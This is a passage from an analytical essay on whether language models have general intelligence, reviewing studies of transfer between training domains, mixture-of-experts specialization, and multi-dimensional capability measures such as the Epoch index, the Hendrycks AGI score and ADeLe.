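Psychologists distinguish ability from achievement. A chemistry exam mainly measures achievement, which is what someone has learned, while the best reasoning tests use problems the person has not seen. Achievement can produce a general factor too. In a country where some children attend school for twelve years and others for four, those with more schooling will do better at both chemistry and history, even if all the children are equally good at learning. Language models differ in how much they have learned from text, so their scores could correlate for the same reason.

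Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence", and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. Most of their tests measured knowledge, and they admitted that none was a really good measure of reasoning about new problems.

In 2011, after IBM's Watson program beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed that experts write a completely new set of intelligence tests for computers. At the first level, programmers could supply data and algorithms for the tests, as they had for *Jeopardy!*. At the second, the computer would have to manage with what it already had, and only success at this level would count as intelligence. Ilić and Gignac, who cite the proposal, think that language models meet the second condition to some extent, because developers know they should not train on the benchmarks.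 That seems generous, since developers can follow this rule and still train on thousands of very similar questions.

Chollet could accept a general factor of achievement, since he never denied that a machine could acquire many skills. A factor in how quickly models learn new games would be harder for a skeptic to dismiss. Li et al. and Battleday et al. have tested models on such games, but the large factor studies use ordinary benchmarks.

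### Differences between models and the structure of one model

Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a general factor in the differences between people does not imply that each brain contains a general intelligence module. Thomson's imaginary people, for example, have a strong general factor, but none of them has such a module. Similarly, if hours of practice perfectly explained why some people play chess better than others, we would still know almost nothing about how anyone chooses a move.

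A weak factor also doesn't show that models lack a general mechanism, because a mechanism that worked equally well in every model would, like the identical generalists, add nothing to the factor. A weakening factor, such as the one Krakauer reports, is therefore not evidence that individual models are becoming less general.

For these reasons, the general factor is only modest evidence against the claim that general intelligence is a myth. It is good evidence against the idea that improving a model at one skill, such as programming, must make it worse at another, such as translation. If that were so, the leading models in one field would tend to lag in others, but they usually don't on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. This holds even if developers worked on each skill separately, because a single network still learned all of them.

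But the factor does not establish that models have one general ability. An intelligence explosion in which a machine becomes better at everything by improving one thing would require such an ability. Thomson's elements, mutualism and the contingent world could all produce similar correlations without it. To choose between these explanations, researchers have to change a model, for example by training it on one kind of task, and see which of its other abilities change.

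## Transfer: whether training on one kind of task improves others

Transfer experiments measure whether training a model on one kind of task changes its performance on another. For example, transfer is positive if training on programming makes the model better at law, and negative if it makes the model worse at law.

If transfer were strong between all fields, a model's breadth would have a common source, as in Epoch AI's "deep" world. If there were no transfer, a broad model would be a collection of separate skills in one network, which Kelly could call a very large Swiss Army knife. Negative transfer would be the kind of trade-off Kelly expected.

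### How to measure transfer

If a model reasons better after computer programs are added to its training text, the improvement may come simply from the longer training, since more training of almost any kind tends to help. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, therefore used two designs, both starting from 132 billion tokens of English web text.

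- In the "competitive" design, the total stays at 132 billion tokens and code replaces some of the text. If a quarter is code, the model sees 33 billion tokens of code and 99 billion of text.
- In the "additive" design, the text stays at 132 billion tokens and the code comes on top. For code to make up a quarter of the total, the model needs 132 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 176 billion tokens, of which 44 billion are code. The researchers also trained a model on 176 billion tokens of text alone, for comparison.

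The competitive design shows how best to divide a fixed amount of training text. But if the model does worse at law, the reason may be only that code replaced legal text. The additive design keeps all the legal text, so a drop in performance there is better evidence that the two kinds of training interfere.

### Does programming help with anything else?

Code is the best-studied case, because many developers suspected that training on programs also improved reasoning. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared a model trained on 100 gigabytes of text and 50 gigabytes of Python programs with two models trained only on text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

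| Test | Text only, 2.6 billion weights | Text and code, 2.6 billion weights | Text only, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 40.9 | 45.5 |
| Legal exam questions | 27.0 | 28.7 | 27.0 |
| Science questions | 45.9 | 46.1 | 45.2 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| Questions about code | 47.0 | 50.5 | 46.9 |

Ma and colleagues concluded that code in pretraining improves reasoning in general, with almost no negative transfer. But most of the gains outside programming are small. The logic scores fit a test of 22 questions, which would mean the model with code got only one more answer right than the text-only model of the same size. Petty and colleagues also point out that the amount of training differed. The model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens, and the smaller text-only model on about 26.5 billion.

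In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues added code later, while training the models to follow instructions. This improved programming but had mixed effects on other tasks. With code added at this stage, the smaller model pretrained only on text did slightly better on the legal questions and slightly worse on science and analogies. If training on code improves a model's general abilities, it seems to do so mainly during pretraining.

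In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six models, each with 470 million weights, on the same budget of 200 billion tokens, varying the share of code from zero to 100%. Scores on reasoning in ordinary language were highest at 25% code, 3.4% above those with no code. (These percentages are relative, so a score of 50 would rise to 51.7.) Scores on general-knowledge questions fell by 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%. The loss of knowledge is unsurprising, because a model can't learn who wrote a novel from a collection of programs. The gain in reasoning is small but more interesting, because the model trained on 25% code had a quarter less ordinary text to learn from.

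The order of training made a bigger difference. One model trained first on 200 billion tokens of programs and web markup, then on 200 billion tokens that were about 90% text. It scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text, although it trained on less than half as much text. Its general knowledge score was about 14% lower.

Petty and colleagues found gains and losses in the same models, which had 374 million weights. Training on more code made them better at arithmetic and at translating English sentences into a formal notation. In one version of the translation task, the fitted trend rises by about 15 percentage points as the share of code goes from zero to 100%. The models apparently got better at working out how the parts of a new sentence fit together. The notation looks a little like code, but practice at closing brackets doesn't seem to explain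 the gain, because more code hardly changed how often the models balanced their brackets.

The same models became worse at rewriting active sentences as passive ones, at finding what words such as "pyre" and "pyrotechnics" have in common, and at answering questions such as how many legs a horse has. These losses appeared in the additive design too, so missing text can't fully explain them. Petty and colleagues also tested the models on the multiple-choice tasks in BigBench, a large and varied collection of tests. In the competitive design, code had no statistically significant effect on the average task, but it made the models' performance more uneven. Its effects varied more from task to task than chance would produce, and some tasks gained a lot.

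### A larger test in 2026

All these models were tiny by current standards. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a collection of about 10 trillion tokens. They trained one model on data that included standalone programs, stripped of comments, and another with those programs replaced by more of the other data. The model trained with programs scored 14% lower on mathematics than the one trained without them, and 47% lower on a set of olympiad problems.

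Zhao and colleagues concluded that pure code competes with mathematics and doesn't improve reasoning in general. They attributed the earlier gains partly to material that mixes code with explanation, which was still in the training data for both of their models. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, counted web markup as code, and markup files contain a lot of ordinary writing.

But "everything else" included mathematics. If programs made up a fifth of the collection, the model without them was trained on a quarter more mathematics, which would raise its mathematics scores even if programs did no harm. The experiment shows the effect of dividing a fixed amount of training differently, and is weak evidence that programs interfere with mathematics.

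The reverse experiment is more informative. Zhao and colleagues removed the mathematics from one model's training data and replaced part of it with extra programs. The model that kept its mathematics therefore saw fewer programs, but it did better at competitive programming, by 37% on one test and 11% on another, which is clear positive transfer. It did 17% worse on a test of predicting what programs do, perhaps because it had seen fewer of them.

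Zhao and colleagues also changed the kind of mathematics in the training data without changing the amount. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish code from other text, and used it to find mathematical passages with a similarly explicit structure. Replacing some of the ordinary mathematics with these passages raised mathematics scores by about 18% on average, though it lowered them by 6% on easy word problems. Programming scores fell by only about 1%. The main thing mathematics and programming have in common may be that both involve setting out a problem in steps.

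The kind of code matters too. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026), which used small, carefully matched sets of about 8,000 samples, reports that reasoning improved most after training on programs of medium complexity, and that some models gained nothing on some tests.

Larger networks may suffer less interference. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and 1 billion weights on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. In the smaller models, a mixture that raised scores on one test often lowered them on closely related ones, while in the larger models scores on related tests tended to rise together. This is consistent with tasks competing for capacity in a small network, but the larger models also trained on more than four times as many tokens. The trend may not hold for less closely related tasks. When Aryabumi and colleagues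 increased model size from 470 million to 2.8 billion weights, the trade-off between writing programs and handling ordinary language grew.

### Training on mathematics

Developers often continue training a model on mathematics after pretraining because a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models trained for reasoning. Most of the models that did well at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other fields, and the training method was the best predictor of which ones did.

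To isolate the effect of the training method, Huan and colleagues trained one pretrained model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives average scores out of 100.

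| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitating solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reward for right answers | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

Imitation improved mathematics scores but more than halved those in the last column, which covers skills such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage. Training on the same problems with rewards didn't cause a similar drop. A network can therefore improve at mathematics without getting much worse at conversation, and at least some negative transfer comes from the training method. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal activity and choice of words much more than rewards did, even on prompts unrelated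 to mathematics. With rewards, the model practices on solutions it already tends to write, so it has less to unlearn.

About two-thirds of the reward-trained model's improvement in other reasoning came from one planning test, on which its score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The low starting score may mean that the model often failed to answer in the required form, and learning to do so is not a transfer of mathematical skill. On the other three tests, which cover science, programming and medicine, training with rewards on mathematics alone still produced a worthwhile gain, raising the average from 36.6 to 46.2. Imitation raised it only to 37.5.

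### Six kinds of problem

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a dataset of about 92,000 checkable problems of six kinds. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a model, each on 3,000 problems of one kind, and tested each copy on all six kinds.

The model improved at mathematics, programming and science even when it had trained on something else. Its performance on logic puzzles, predicting what programs do, and questions about tables improved much only when it had trained on that kind of problem. Within mathematics and programming, training in other fields helped most on the easier tests and considerably less on hard competition problems.

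Two studies support this pattern. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on any of four fields raised a small Qwen model's score on a standard mathematics test by about 20 percentage points. Science scores improved somewhat, but logic and puzzle scores hardly improved without direct training. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Transfer in the opposite direction was weaker, as rewarding verifiably correct answers improved open-ended responses only up to a point.

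Chat prompts probably did not teach the model algebra. Cheng and colleagues suggest that in familiar fields, reinforcement learning mainly brings out skills the model acquired in pretraining. They cite experiments in which random or even incorrect rewards raised mathematics scores. If this is right, much of the apparent transfer to mathematics happens without knowledge moving from one subject to another. The model is like a student who already knows the material and gets better marks in several subjects after learning to check each step before answering.

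Logic puzzles are a better test of whether new skills spread, because they are probably rarer in pretraining text, and models showed little transfer on them. This makes it less likely that one general reasoning ability improves whenever a model practices any kind of reasoning. However, the evidence comes mostly from Qwen models, and the results might differ in other model families, where Cheng and colleagues note that random rewards worked much less well.

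Limited transfer would also help explain the heavy spending on practice environments for particular industries. Epoch AI quotes the writer Steve Newman, who says a trillion-dollar question is how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", that is, by training a model for every sort of task that might come up.

In the Guru experiments, a model trained on all six kinds of problem together did about as well on each as a model trained on that kind alone, and sometimes better. The mixture contained all 18,000 problems from the six separate sets, so the design was closer to Petty's additive one than to a fixed budget. But interference appeared when Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on the harder mathematics problems. Compared with training on the full range, this raised its score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered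 its score on a set of simple programming tasks from 82.3% to 73.1%.

### Are general models specialized inside?

Goldfeder and colleagues see interference between tasks as a basic reason to prefer specialists. Each training example adjusts the network's weights, and when examples from two tasks push the same weight in opposite directions, the result may be a compromise that suits neither task. The tasks can also compete for the network's limited capacity. Goldfeder and colleagues compare this to ecology, where an organism with traits for several environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them.

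Goldfeder and colleagues see further support in the design of many large models. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain small sub-networks, called experts, and a router. The router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Goldfeder and colleagues call such routing "a technological acknowledgment of this limitation" and say that these models do best through "internal specialization", so in their view a general-purpose model is a group of specialists with a router that chooses among them.

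This design also saves computation, because it lets engineers give a network far more weights without using all of them on every token. Its popularity therefore doesn't show that they found generality unworkable. Zhao and colleagues also saw similar trade-offs between fields in networks with and without experts, so routing evidently doesn't remove the problem that engineers supposedly adopted it to address.

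Researchers have also found that experts don't divide the work as neatly as their name suggests. According to *RouterInterp* (2026), the developers of Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer, looked for experts in particular subjects. They found that text from different sources went to much the same experts, and that routing followed grammar more closely than topic. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that experts' jobs are much narrower than a whole subject. Some experts in the early layers deal with parts of words, some in the middle layers with connecting words such as "and" and "that", and some in deeper layers with knowledge of a subject.

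Other researchers had reported experts that preferred particular subjects. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile the two findings. In six models, they measured how much each neuron, an individual unit inside an expert, contributed to the network's output on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. They then picked out the top 6.25% of neurons for each kind of material.

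Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared only 15% to 24%. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%. So the models use substantially different neurons for different subjects, but those neurons are spread across experts that also serve other subjects. Some experts contain more than their share of the neurons for one subject, and the router tends to send them more of that subject's tokens.

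Task format mattered as well as subject. Within the same subject, multiple-choice questions and tasks that required a written answer shared only about 35% of their top neurons on average. Some neurons that appear specific to medicine may instead be specific to answering multiple-choice questions.

Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a general model contains a good deal of specialization, which counts against the idea that one general mechanism produces all its abilities. But specialization inside the model doesn't make its abilities any less broad. They describe the human brain as "a system of systems", and people don't have a narrower range of abilities because different parts of the brain handle speech and balance. The experts in a network are also trained together, and every token passes through layers they share.

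### Specialists and generalists

Goldfeder and colleagues' best example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its developers designed both the network and its training for that task, and it became far more accurate than earlier methods. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that a system asked to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would predict the shapes less well than a specialist, unless it became specialized internally. That exception makes the prediction hard to refute, because they could attribute any generalist's win over a specialist to internal specialization.

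General-purpose models have already overtaken specialized programs in other fields, including, as Epoch AI notes, language tasks. Some well-known specialized models remain, such as OpenAI's Codex series for programming, but most leading models are designed to handle all kinds of tasks.

The Guru study includes a more direct comparison. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on all six kinds of problem and compared it with Open-Reasoner-Zero, which another team had trained mainly on mathematics. Both started from the same pretrained model with 32 billion weights. The scores are out of 100.

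| Test | Trained on six kinds of problem | Trained mainly on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition | 34.9 | 47.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 50.6 | 55.7 |
| Competitive programming | 29.3 | 22.0 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 45.2 | 0.5 |
| Average of 17 tests | 54.2 | 47.5 |

The specialist won at mathematics, as Kelly would have predicted. It also won at science, which was not its main subject, and that looks like positive transfer. But it scored close to zero on the logic puzzles. A second model trained mainly on mathematics, however, scored only 27.2 in the competition, well below the generalist. The three teams used different data and amounts of training, so it is unclear from these results how much of each difference comes from specialization.

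A specialist model is probably more likely to keep its lead over general models when its subject has little in common with others. Translation, summarizing and answering questions all draw on grammar, vocabulary and facts about the world, so a model can learn much of what it needs for one from text about the others. Most of that text contains little information about how a chain of amino acids folds, so AlphaFold had less to gain from general training, and a design suited to proteins gave it a large advantage.

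Generalists also have an advantage unrelated to transfer. A company can sell one large model to programmers, lawyers and scientists, so it can spend far more on it than a specialist's developers could recover from a single market. The generalist might then win at every task even if none of its skills helped the others. A specialist with the same budget might still beat it, which would matter to someone deciding what to build. But Kelly predicted that specialized machines would be better at each task, and a generalist that wins because of a bigger budget still counts against that prediction.

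## Whether intelligence can have many dimensions and a machine still be general

Since training on one skill often does little for others, a language model's abilities must be at least partly separate. Kelly expected this of every mind and thought it ruled out both superhuman and general intelligence. The argument in Kelly's essay runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and short-term memory, and a mind can have more or less of each.
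2. So nobody can rank minds on a single scale.
3. So "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.
4. Nor is any mind general-purpose, because a designer can't optimize every dimension at once.

Kelly compares the single scale of intelligence to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Every species alive today has an equally long line of ancestors, so bacteria are as highly evolved as we are, and biologists now draw living species around the rim of a circle. But an equally long history doesn't imply equal ability, since humans can do algebra and bacteria can't.

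The claim that intelligence has many dimensions is plausible on other grounds. The question is how much follows from it.

### Three systems and three abilities

Suppose three systems have the following scores out of 100. The numbers are invented.

| System | Reasoning | Memory | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 30 |

A beats B on all three abilities, so it is ahead on any weighted average. C beats A on reasoning and memory but loses on vision, so neither is ahead overall until someone decides how much vision matters. If vision has a weight of *w* and the other two abilities share the rest equally, A's average is 80 − 20*w* and C's is 90 − 60*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.25. With a weight of 10% on vision, C wins by 84 to 78, and with a weight of 50%, A wins by 70 to 60.

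Having several dimensions makes only some comparisons indeterminate, so Kelly is right about A and C but wrong about A and B.

Whether a system is general-purpose is a separate question. Suppose ordinary tasks require a score of at least 50 on each ability. Then only A qualifies. C reasons and remembers better than A, but it is useless for anything that requires good eyesight. A system qualifies by scoring adequately on many dimensions, so A would pass even if three unrelated mechanisms produced its scores. Generality therefore doesn't require intelligence to be one thing, though someone still has to choose the list of abilities and the passing mark.

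Kelly's other reasons don't change this. A mind in a corner of the space of possible minds can still do many tasks. The training experiments found trade-offs, but these only lower some scores, and a system stays general-purpose as long as none of its scores falls too far.

### Felten's center fielder

In his 2017 reply to Kelly on the Princeton CITP blog, Ed Felten illustrated the point about A and B with baseball. Playing center field takes skills such as running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at each of these, so each is a better center fielder than he is, even though the job has many dimensions. Felten had no view on whether human intelligence has one dimension or several, and he thought the question was open for machines. If machine intelligence has many dimensions, he expected machines to overtake people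 gradually, one dimension at a time.

One reader objected that we know what skills a center fielder needs but know much less about the components of intelligence. This matters because the longer the list of components, the harder it is for anyone to be ahead on all of them. Humans beat squirrels at most kinds of thinking, but not at all of them if the list includes remembering where thousands of acorns are buried.

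If ten abilities were unrelated, the chance that one of two randomly chosen people would be ahead on all ten would be 2 × (1/2)^10, or 1 in 512. If the abilities instead correlate at 0.5, about the level in human test batteries, and scores follow a bell curve, the chance rises to 2 in 11. Even then, most pairs have no clear winner, so calling one mind smarter than another in ordinary cases requires a looser standard than Felten's.

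### A general factor above separate abilities

Psychologists have long used models in which intelligence has both many dimensions and a general factor. The best known goes back to John Carroll's 1993 survey of decades of factor analyses. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarizes Carroll's scheme as three levels, with the general factor, *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning about new problems, visual processing and short-term memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Later psychologists merged this scheme with an older one to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which guides the design of most modern intelligence tests.

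A simple version shows how the levels fit together. Suppose a person's score on a vocabulary test is

0.7 × general ability + 0.5 × verbal ability + 0.51 × everything specific to that test

where all three quantities are independent and have a variance of 1. The squares of the weights are 0.49, 0.25 and 0.26, so general ability accounts for 49% of the variance in scores and verbal ability for 25%. Another verbal test with the same weights would share both of these parts, and the two would correlate at 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74. A spatial test with the same weight on general ability would share only the general part, so its correlation with the vocabulary test would be 0.49. The people in this example have a general factor, yet two of them with the same general ability can differ greatly in verbal skill.

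So the first step of Kelly's argument, that intelligence has many dimensions, is compatible with a general factor. Kelly even describes the different kinds of thinking as "co-dependent", much as in the theory of mutualism, which explains how a general factor can arise without a single general capacity.

### Intelligence as a useful summary

Scott Alexander proposed a looser standard in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). Alexander thinks that most concepts are bundles of useful correlations. Calling the boxer Mike Tyson stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that Tyson would beat her at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and similar contests. Someone who would win one of these contests would usually win the others, so the word "stronger" saves time. The word fails in close cases. Tyson might beat Arnold Schwarzenegger at boxing and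 lose to him at lifting, and then there may be no answer to which of them is stronger.

Alexander treats intelligence the same way. Einstein is smarter than a toddler, but the question of whether he is smarter than Beethoven may have no answer. The concept would be worthless if the component skills were unrelated, but scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, correlate at 0.72. That is close to the correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands, which is 0.76.

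*contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that the concept of intelligence has to be broken up for AI models because they consist of several distinct functions. But arms and legs are distinct too, and people still speak of a person's overall strength. Alexander's view requires only that abilities correlate, and earlier generations of language models fit it well. GPT-4 beats GPT-2 at nearly everything, so calling it smarter is as natural as calling Einstein smarter than a toddler.

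It is less clear that "smarter" works for comparing a model with a person, because the SAT correlation describes only differences among people. If a machine can be good at one skill and bad at another that usually goes with it in people, "smarter" doesn't summarize how the machine compares with a person, and the argument about superintelligence depends on that comparison.

### No natural weights and no natural unit

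Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, develops the best case for Kelly's side. Lewis accepts that one axis summarizes differences among people fairly well, and another does so for language models, because the members of each group resemble each other. But the two axes correlate poorly. We call a model's skills uneven because we take human skills as the standard, just as Lewis suggests a bat scientist would describe humans as having "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar".

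No fact determines how much mathematics should count relative to verbal skill in a measure of general ability. If evaluators add difficult coding tests to an index, a model that is good at coding will rise in the ranking even though it hasn't changed.

The size of a difference is even harder to establish than its direction. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as one from 20 to 30, but nobody can say whether a rise in IQ from 85 to 100 is as large as one from 130 to 145. Test designers make the steps equal by fitting the scores to a bell curve. The Epoch Capabilities Index bases its steps on an S-shaped curve that relates a model's capability to its benchmark score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that goes from 27% to 50% gains one unit, and a model that goes from 50% to 88% gains two. Other curves fit the scores just as well and would give different steps.

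Lewis gives an example from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The figure was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to this time, one update added more capability than the entire history of computing up to Opus 4.5. If each doubling of the time is an equal step in capability, the update added about one and a third steps. The measurements don't favor either description.

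This supports Kelly's complaint that nobody has shown AI getting exponentially smarter. It also undermines Kelly's statement that intelligence is "clearly not increasing exponentially", since a quantity without a unit has no definite rate of growth. But Lewis agrees that test scores still mostly rank systems correctly. A model that gets more answers right on a decent mathematics test is probably better at mathematics. A system that beats people at every kind of thinking on a reasonable list would therefore be smarter than people, even if nobody could say by how much.

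### People and models on the same tests

A September 2026 extension of the Epoch index tests how widely a single capability scale applies. It adds nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, and treats them as test-takers alongside the models. The original index's single number per test-taker can't describe the results, because it implies that whoever has the higher number should score higher on every benchmark. But most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than guessing on advanced science questions, while many models do the opposite.

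The extended index describes each test-taker by four abilities and weights them separately for each benchmark. It predicts scores left out of the calculation much better than a single-ability version does.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Leading models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Science | Graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics | Above every human group |
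| Long tasks | Software repair, freelance projects | About level with skilled non-specialists |
| Older question-answering tests | Reading and general knowledge | Unknown |

On one set of biology questions, the best model scored 87.5% and experts scored 60.5%. The gap probably reflects how much the models recall across a whole field more than how well they would do research. The last row is unknown because nobody has run the older tests on recent models.

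These results are good evidence for Kelly's premise that intelligence has several dimensions, and they match the gradual overtaking that Felten predicted. The details are shaky, though, because only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six for each test-taker. Without extra assumptions, the calculation gave different answers each time, so the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as skilled non-specialists at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the models were still below average people on the puzzles. The data also predate November's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-2, so the experts' lead on puzzles may already be gone.

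### A score in ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". It takes its list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, leaving out physical skills. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
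|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 matched an educated adult in reading, writing and mathematics but scored zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept a long prompt as a substitute for memory. They call it a "capability contortion" because it uses a strength to hide a weakness, and it becomes impractical for work that builds up over weeks.

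They acknowledge that their total depends on their choices and that other weights could be reasonable. They also acknowledge that the total would not show that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory had a kind of amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows how much the method of averaging matters. The ordinary average for a version of GPT-5's profile is 58%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 16%. The harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more, is about zero. Fourati recommends averaging over a range of such methods, which gives 24%.

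Even the 16% depends heavily on how Fourati handles the zero for memory. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces that score with one part in a million. Replacing it with 1% instead would raise the result to about 39%. GPT-5 is the same model in every case, so we can't use these percentages to judge how close it is to general intelligence, and its profile of scores is much more informative.

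Requiring full marks on every ability is also a stricter standard than we ordinarily apply to people, and many would fail it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that scoring 100 points means mastering everything on the list, which takes more than a college degree. A deaf person would lose most of the points for hearing, and the amnesic patient Henry Molaison would have lost most of those for memory storage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the test as requiring parity across the whole profile, which is why such an uneven model fails.

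In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so newer models have no official score. The ARC-AGI results show that these newer models are clearly better at reasoning about new problems. Memory storage is harder to judge now that agents keep notes.

The lack of an agreed test became obvious in September 2026, when Jensen Huang of Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. It checks Astra against many tests that researchers have proposed, and finds results for only some of them. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on a benchmark of business workflows. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure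 how uneven Astra is, but it does show that a high score in one field didn't guarantee a high score in another.

### Predicting success from a profile

If a list of separate abilities describes a model better than one number does, it should also better predict what the model can do. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a system for making such predictions that rates questions and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves.

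The method works like this:

1. A language model reads each question and, following written guidelines, rates how much it demands on each scale, from 0 for nothing to 5 or more.
2. The model under test answers thousands of questions. Its ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.
3. To predict how the model will do on a new question, the researchers compare the question's demands with the model's abilities.

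Zhou and colleagues give a simplified example with four scales. A model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. But the model's abilities average 2.25 and the question's demands average 1.25, so anyone who saw only the averages would expect the model to succeed.

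Microsoft's *ADeLe* rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and tested 15 models. Newer models were generally better, but not on every scale. Bigger models mainly had more knowledge, while models that reason at length before answering gained in logic, abstraction and understanding people. The paper also reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another, because the two demand very different amounts of reasoning. People who disagree about whether a model can reason may just be looking at different benchmarks.

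Unlike a factor analysis or the Epoch index, ADeLe doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample, so a model's profile stays the same when a competitor releases a better one. But the scales don't solve Lewis's problem. Experts wrote the guidelines that define each level, so nothing ensures that going from 1 to 2 is as big a step as going from 3 to 4. The choice of scales is also partly arbitrary. The ADeLe Team thinks this matters little as long as someone checks which scales help to predict results. That answer is sensible for engineering, and it implies that intelligence may have no single correct list of dimensions.

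Microsoft reports that ADeLe predicts the results of models such as GPT-4o with about 88% accuracy. The ADeLe Team's chart shows 0.88 for GPT-4o on a slightly different measure, which is how often the method gave a question the model answered correctly a better chance of success than one it got wrong. For kinds of task the method had not seen before, it ranked 85% of these pairs correctly. A profile of abilities therefore predicts a good deal about unfamiliar tasks, but in about one pair in seven the model failed the question that the method rated as easier for it.

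## Uneven skills and failures on slightly altered problems

There are two likely reasons why a model fails a question that should be easy for it. Its skills may be jagged, so that it is weak in that whole field, or brittle, so that it solves most questions of that kind but not this version. Critics often treat these as the same problem.

A model with uneven skills can still be general, as long as none of its gaps is deep enough to stop it from doing ordinary work. Failures on slightly altered problems are more damaging to the case for generality, because they cast doubt on the test results used to show a model's breadth. Each result matters only if it reflects a skill, such as school arithmetic, that extends beyond the questions on the test. If adding an irrelevant remark to a problem makes the model fail, its skill is narrower than school arithmetic, and the whole list of results may exaggerate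 its breadth.

### The consultants' experiment

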